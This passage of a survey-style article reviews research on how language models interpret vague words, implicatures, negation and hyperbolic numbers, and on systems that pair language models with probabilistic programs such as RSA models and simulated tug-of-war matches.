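| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 60% to 70% |
| drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The order is roughly right, apart from "moderately", which the model may have interpreted as advice to keep things moderate. When the instruction included the current allocation, the choice of word mattered less at higher allocations. Starting from 0% or 5%, weak and strong words led to results about 40 points apart. Starting from 75%, all ten words led to 80%. Some of this is good pragmatics, since "drastically" cannot mean a rise of 50 points when only 25 are left. But a user who types "slightly" would be surprised to get the same result as with "drastically".

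Tabach has no human answers to compare with the model's and ordered the words partly by judgement. The experiment therefore shows that the model merges words, but not that people distinguish them.

### Implicature

The inference from "some" to "not all" is the most popular test of implicature, but it is a poor one. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) asked models whether implied statements were true or false, and had 90 people rate the same statements.

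| Source of the implicature | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" in recorded telephone calls | 100% | 100% |
| Neighbouring sentences in newspaper articles | 90% | 94% |
| Invented question-and-answer exchanges | 91% | 81% |
| Remarks in recorded telephone calls | 78% | 60% |

A follow-up test removed the context and the utterance and left only the implied statement. Two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, still got every "some" item right. "Not all places nail them for tax" is believable whether or not anybody has said "some places nail them for tax". In RSA terms, the starting beliefs already settled the answer, so the item could not show whether the model drew the inference. A fair test would need cases where "all" is more likely beforehand.

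Every model except Llama 3.3 70B did worse than guessing on the remarks from real calls. In one call, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that they play golf near home.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested whether models give up an implicature when the speaker cancels it. If Bo offers help and Aya answers that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, Bo will conclude that he can help by buying them. If Aya adds that Cai must have got around to it by now, Bo should drop that conclusion. On the recorded calls, people drew the implicature and lowered their ratings after the cancellation for 72% of items. The best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, did so for 40%, and GPT-5.4 did so for 32%.

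The comparison between those two models is shaky. For open models, any fall in the probability of "true" counted as an update. For GPT-5.4, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues had to estimate the probability from ten sampled answers, so a small fall would usually not show up. The human figures are not quite comparable either, because they depend on whether a rating was above that participant's own average. Still, these differences in method cannot easily explain the gap of more than 30 points between people and models.

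Scoring every missing implicature as a mistake is also questionable, because implicatures differ in strength. Most listeners take "some cookies" to mean "not all", but far fewer take "the soup is warm" to mean that it is not hot. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested small Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models on 60 word pairs like some/all and warm/hot, with 100 sentences for each. Only some combinations of model and prompt showed a gradual change from strong pairs to weak ones. Under accuracy scoring, a model that always draws the inference gets a perfect score even though it misinterprets sentences like "the soup is warm". *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) warns that efforts to make models more pragmatic can cause this error by pushing every pair towards the enriched meaning.

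The test method also made a large difference. When Cho asked the Qwen models which conclusion followed, in many cases they chose the pragmatic one almost every time. When Cho instead compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good", the same models rarely favoured the pragmatic sentence. Hu and Levy, by contrast, found that comparing probabilities usually works at least as well as asking. Cho's probability comparison likely favoured the pragmatic sentence less because that sentence always has the extra word "not", and longer strings tend to have lower probabilities.

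Other evidence conflicts on whether models are too literal. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models handle the truth conditions of "if" sentences but tend to stick to the literal meaning where people infer more. They hardly ever recognised sentences like "If you're hungry, there's soup in the fridge", where the soup is there either way. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026), by contrast, re-examined a test on which models had seemed to do worse than people. It argues that the test overestimated people and underestimated models, and that both had most trouble with questions that invite a reasonable inference beyond the literal words, which counts as an error if the answer key is strictly literal.

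### Negation

Negation, already a known weakness, caused the clearest failures in the tug-of-war test. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Truong and colleagues that larger models were no better, and sometimes worse, at detecting a "not" until instruction training helped.

The strongest models now handle negation very well when the prompt spells out what "not" means. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, used sets of rules in which it can mean several things. Suppose the pump is faulty if the valve is not, and the valve is faulty if the pump is not. There are two consistent accounts, one with a faulty pump and one with a faulty valve. Whether the pump is faulty then depends on the convention in force:

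- If a statement holds when it is true in at least one account, the answer is yes.
- If it has to be true in every account, the answer is no.
- A convention with three truth values leaves it undefined.
- A program that searches for a proof goes round in circles and never stops.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed the stated convention on all 120 such programs. Open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the convention.

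"Not strong" is different because no convention fixes its meaning. Taken literally, it keeps the threshold for "strong" and reverses the inequality. A listener may take it to mean something weaker or stronger than that, depending on why they think the speaker didn't say "weak". Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to rate an implied statement as less likely even when the speaker explicitly denied it, which suggests that skill with formal rules does not carry over completely to conversation. The largest open models they tested had about 70 billion parameters, so the results are not a good guide to the best current models.

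Nobody appears to have repeated the tug-of-war test on a current model, so the evidence that models misjudge "weak" and "not strong" comes from a model that was already in use in early 2023. *MASP* (Gao, Ding and Liu, 2025) presents more than 80,000 inference questions on phrases such as "very long" and "not very long", which would help to extend the test to other adjectives. Repeating the test on the leading commercial models would require repeated sampling or asking the models to state percentages, since most services no longer provide the probability of an arbitrary line of code.

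## Combining a language model with explicit probabilistic inference

In the tug-of-war test, a language model had to supply a distribution over thresholds from its own token probabilities, and it got "weak" and "not strong" wrong. In another design, the model does less. It writes the formal pieces, such as conditions and queries, and a separate program calculates the probabilities that follow from them. A model and a theorem prover divide the work in the same way, except that the prover's answer is "true" or "false" instead of a probability.

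### From sentences to simulated matches

Wong and colleagues proposed this design in 2023, with tug-of-war as their first example. It works in three steps:

1. A person writes a world model, in this case the Church program for tug-of-war with its random strengths and laziness.
2. Codex translates each sentence, given a prompt with the program and a handful of example translations. A statement becomes a condition and a question becomes a query. The user marks which is which.
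3. Church simulates players and matches, discards every simulation that breaks a condition, and answers the query from the 1,000 that it keeps.

In their story, Josh beats Lio, then Alex, then the two of them together. From these results, Church estimated Josh's expected strength at a little under one standard deviation above average and gave a newcomer, Gabe, a 23.9% chance of beating him. Gabe then beats Josh. Remarks about Josh that don't mention Gabe can still change the estimate of Gabe's strength. It goes down if the listener also hears that Josh has "a propensity to slack off", because Josh may not have been trying, and goes up if Josh is "rarely lazy".

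The translation keeps only the information that the program can represent. "Even working as a team, Lio and Alex still could not beat Josh" suggests that the two worked well together, but the program has no variable for coordination, so Codex wrote only that they did not win.

### Can Jill beat Jane?

Lipkin and colleagues suggested a harder question for such a system, though they did not run it: "Can Jill, a very strong beginner, beat Jane, a somewhat strong intermediate?" With their version of the program, in which beginners average 30 and intermediates 50, a translation could look like this:

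```
(condition (equal? (league 'jill) 'beginner))
(condition (> (strength 'jill) 60))
(condition (equal? (league 'jane) 'intermediate))
(condition (> (strength 'jane) 60))
(query (won-against '(jill) '(jane)))
```

The engine draws a strength for each woman from her league's bell curve and keeps only the draws in which both exceed 60, about 2 in 100. Jill is stronger in 38% of those. The program also makes each player lazy half the time on average. When only one is lazy, the other almost always wins, which raises Jill's chance of winning to 44%.

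Everything here is mechanical except the two 60s. They come from the translation step, and that is the step that still needs a distribution over θ. Jill's threshold alone can change the answer from "probably not" to "probably":

| Threshold for Jill | Jill is the stronger | Jill wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 33% |
| 60 | 38% | 44% |
| 70 | 69% | 60% |

In Wong and colleagues' theory, a sentence's meaning is a probability distribution over pieces of code, but in their examples Codex wrote a single piece of code with one number. It translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60, "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9, and "several of the faculty" as at least three people. Wong and colleagues call such choices arbitrary but reasonable.

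If a language model gives Jill's three thresholds probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, one can run the program once for each threshold and average the answers using those weights, which gives 45%. Letting the program draw θ itself and then apply the condition would be a mistake, because more simulated Jills pass a low threshold than a high one. The surviving draws would have thresholds of 50, 60 and 70 in proportions of 59%, 33% and 8%, and her estimated chance of winning would drop to 39%. The literal listener's interpretation of "strong" is biased toward low thresholds in the same way. An RSA calculation inside the program would correct for this, but it would need a list of other things the speaker could have said. For negated sentences such as "not strong", Lipkin and colleagues suggest a mixture, in which the inference engine takes the language model's thresholds as starting guesses and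 revises them.

### A million-dollar coffee

The best test of such a mixture uses numbers that speakers do not mean literally. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) studied two effects. The first is hyperbole, as when someone says a kettle "cost $10,000" to mean that it was too expensive. The second is the pragmatic halo, in which people tend to hear "$50" as "about $50" but "$48" as exactly $48.

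Tsvilodub and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro short dialogues about the price of a kettle, a watch or a laptop. The speaker named a price between $50 and about $10,000, either round or a few dollars off a round number, and the model estimated the probability of each possible true price. They averaged ten answers per question and compared the averages with people's answers from a 2014 experiment by Kao and colleagues.

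The models interpreted prices too literally. Only Claude became steadily more likely to interpret a stated price as an exaggeration as the price rose, and its interpretations of kettle prices were the closest to people's. The models also reversed the halo effect. People slightly favoured the exact reading for sharp numbers, whereas the models strongly favoured it for round ones. In a separate test, the prompt gave the true price and asked whether the buyer thought the item was expensive. People inferred more annoyance from an exaggerated price than from an accurate one. GPT-4o-mini inferred almost the same amount from both, and Claude inferred more from the accurate price.

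However, the models' estimates of how likely each price was before anyone spoke correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. The models' estimates of whether a buyer would find a given price expensive correlated with people's at 0.78 to 0.97. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore put these estimates into the RSA model that Kao and colleagues had built.

Basic RSA cannot handle hyperbole, because its literal listener rules out every price except the one stated. Kao and colleagues' version adds the speaker's feelings and goals. The speaker may want to convey the price, the annoyance, or both. In an invented example, a kettle costs $50 with probability 0.999 and $10,000 with probability 0.001. One buyer in ten is annoyed at paying $50, and everybody is annoyed at paying $10,000. Half of speakers want to convey the price and half only their feelings.

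1. A literal listener who hears "$10,000" is certain that the speaker is annoyed. After "$50" the chance is only 10%.
2. An annoyed speaker who wants to convey only the feeling therefore says "$10,000" with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or 0.91, even if the kettle cost $50.
3. The pragmatic listener gives the $50 explanation a weight of 0.999 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.91, or 0.045. The $10,000 explanation gets about 0.001, because such kettles are so rare.
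4. The listener ends up 98% sure that the kettle cost $50, and certain that the speaker is annoyed.

To produce the halo effect, the model also lets speakers aim to convey an approximate price and slightly penalizes sharp numbers.

The table gives the correlation with people's answers over all pairs of stated and true prices.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
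| Model answers directly | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Prompt with a worked example of RSA-style reasoning | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Prompt with a worked example about typical prices only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| RSA calculation with the model's price and annoyance estimates | over 0.9 | over 0.9 | over 0.9 |
| The same, with the model also estimating what speakers would say | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The jump to over 0.9 is large, but the language models supplied only the background knowledge. The reasoning came from an RSA model that Kao and colleagues had designed to explain these same answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues also fitted two of its settings to the human data: the penalty for using a sharp number and an adjustment for people's reluctance to give extreme ratings. The direct answers used neither the RSA model nor the fitted settings. In the simpler prompting tests, an example that covered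 only what a toaster normally costs helped more than one that also explained the speaker's goals, so much of the models' trouble may have been a failure to use what they knew about prices.

### Why the models' speakers made it worse

In the last row of the table, the language model also replaced step 2 of the kettle calculation. For each true price, feeling and goal, it estimated how likely the speaker was to name a given price. The correlations fell to about 0.8, still far above those for the direct answers.

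The listener multiplies the speaker's probability by the prior, so a poor estimate of one can cancel a good estimate of the other. If a model put the chance that an annoyed buyer would say "$10,000" about a $50 kettle at 0.01 instead of 0.91, the listener in the example would be only 34% sure that the kettle cost $50, even with the same knowledge of prices. GPT-4o-mini may well make errors of this kind. When Tsvilodub and colleagues let it complete the buyer's sentence freely, it named higher prices if the buyer wanted to sound annoyed, averaging $590 across the three items compared with $342 otherwise. But it never went above $150 for the kettle, so it may give "$10,000" a very low probability. Llama's speaker probabilities also differed from RSA's in Jian and Siddharth's furniture game.

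In *(RSA)²*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) model a listener who considers several rhetorical strategies, such as speaking literally, ironically or with exaggeration, instead of the speaker's motives. Each strategy has its own rule for what a sentence can mean, which someone still has to write. During a blizzard, "The weather is amazing" can mean "terrible" under irony but only "amazing" under literal speech, and the listener averages the results, weighted by how likely each strategy is. On Kao and colleagues' price data and a set of ironic remarks about the weather, this method matched people about as well as the versions that model feelings, and often better.

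### Which parts a language model can fill

In *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025) replaced the hand-written parts of an RSA model, one at a time, with GPT-4o-mini. In their main example, a customer asks for iced tea in a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. Across 30 such stories, 52% of people's replies offered the closest substitute, 18% offered a less similar option, 10% listed everything and 20% offered nothing. Nobody offered only the unrelated option, such as the Chardonnay.

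Most of the mixed versions had a Jensen-Shannon divergence from human responses close to that of the hand-built model. The version in which the language model filled every role was among the best, and did better than a single prompt that described the whole chain of reasoning. The language model was good at proposing what else a person might say and at rating how well each drink would suit the customer. But the researchers had to add "offer nothing" and "offer everything" to its lists of replies by rule.

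The language model was weaker at judging whether a reply was literally true. Jian and Siddharth found the same weakness on a small scale. When judging whether a description fitted a piece of furniture, a simple rule was right 99.9% of the time and a prompted Llama 97.3%. Every later step in RSA depends on these judgements, so it makes sense to use ordinary code for them wherever possible.

### Systems that write the whole program

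In the designs so far, a person writes the world model. Newer systems have the language model write that too. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built one called the Model Synthesis Architecture, or MSA. For each new story, Llama 3.1 70B does the following:

1. It translates the sentences into conditions and queries that use functions nobody has defined yet.
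2. It writes down in English the background knowledge the story calls for, eight times over, and rates the versions to pick the best.
3. It writes a program that defines the missing functions, and an inference engine runs it.

They tested it on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the hardest experiment, people who did not know the purpose of the study added remarks to the stories. One wrote that Ness had just had an energy drink, and the system multiplied Ness's pulling strength by 1.3. A program fixed in advance would not have had a variable for the energy drink.

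Participants gave five guesses per question to show their uncertainty. Wong and colleagues used earth mover's distance to compare the spread of these guesses with the system's output. The system's output was about as close to people's guesses as one half of the participants' guesses were to the other half's. The system matched people better than the same Llama model alone, with or without written reasoning, and the gap was widest for the improvised remarks. Llama alone tended to overreact to a surprise, such as a fast racer's single loss. On biathlon the two did about equally well. The comparison did not include a reasoning model, which would probably do better alone but might also write better programs. The human data were also noisy, and only 20 participants did the experiment with improvised remarks.

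The system's programs were also too similar, and gave smoother, less certain distributions than people did. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) gets variety by having Llama 3.3 70B write 1,024 programs for each problem. The software runs them all and weights each program's answer in proportion to how well the program predicted the data. In one problem, it rained on 8 of 22 days, mostly in runs, including the last three days. A plain average of the programs gives a 57% chance of rain the next day. The weighted average gives 79%, because nearly all the weight goes to one program that tracks runs of several days.

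For four of the five problems, between 55% and 97% of the programs ran. For the fifth, the density of gold along a rod, about 1% ran, so Domke had to generate 16,384 programs. Generating 1,024 programs took 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Weighting the programs by fit had no obvious benefit over a plain average in the polling and temperature problems. It would also be wrong for the thresholds in Jill's case. A program with the threshold "above 50" fits more players than one with "above 70", so weighting by fit would bring back the bias towards low thresholds.

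*Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) runs the programs in advance to produce training data. A language model wrote 14,912 scenarios about sport, health and everyday matters, with a program for each. Inference on these programs produced distributions over answers to 59,633 questions, and the researchers trained small models to reproduce them. On sports stories with patterns of results left out of the training data, Llama 3 8B's fit to people's average answers (R²) rose from 0.51 to 0.78, compared with 0.77 for MSA's programs. Training on the whole distribution worked better than training on its average.

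Zhang and colleagues also report that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger model, was further from the programs' answers than the untrained Llama. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the programs' answers depend on assumptions that a language model made up, such as how much effort varies between matches, and Gemini may have assumed something else. The comparison with people does not have this problem, but it covers only sport.

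### What each design costs and where it goes wrong

| | The model supplies the distribution | The model writes code and an engine infers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One probability per candidate, or repeated samples | Model calls plus simulation, which is slow when the conditions describe something rare |
| Transparency | Only the final probabilities are visible | Each assumption is a line of code that a person can change |
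| New phrases | Accepts any phrase, but may misjudge it, as with "not strong" | Limited to the program's variables, unless the model writes a new program |
| Where errors enter | In the distribution itself, with no visible cause | In the translation, the world model and the chosen numbers |

The Jill and Jane example shows how much computation simulation can take. About 2% of the simulated matches meet the conditions, so getting 1,000 usable matches takes about 50,000 attempts, and each further condition lowers that percentage. For this reason, Wong and colleagues halved the number of samples for the improvised remarks in 2025. Zhang and colleagues' trained model avoids this computation by answering in one step, but it doesn't produce code that a person could check.

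An inference engine, like a theorem prover, cannot check whether the code matches the sentence's meaning. One remark in the MSA experiments was that Kay pulled a shoulder muscle in the first match, which "limited their pulling output going forward". The system's programs often got the timing of such injuries wrong until Wong and colleagues gave it ready-made functions for "before" and "after". The faulty programs could still run and return a smooth distribution. The mistake can be found by reading the code, but not from a list of probabilities alone, so catching it depends on someone reading the code.
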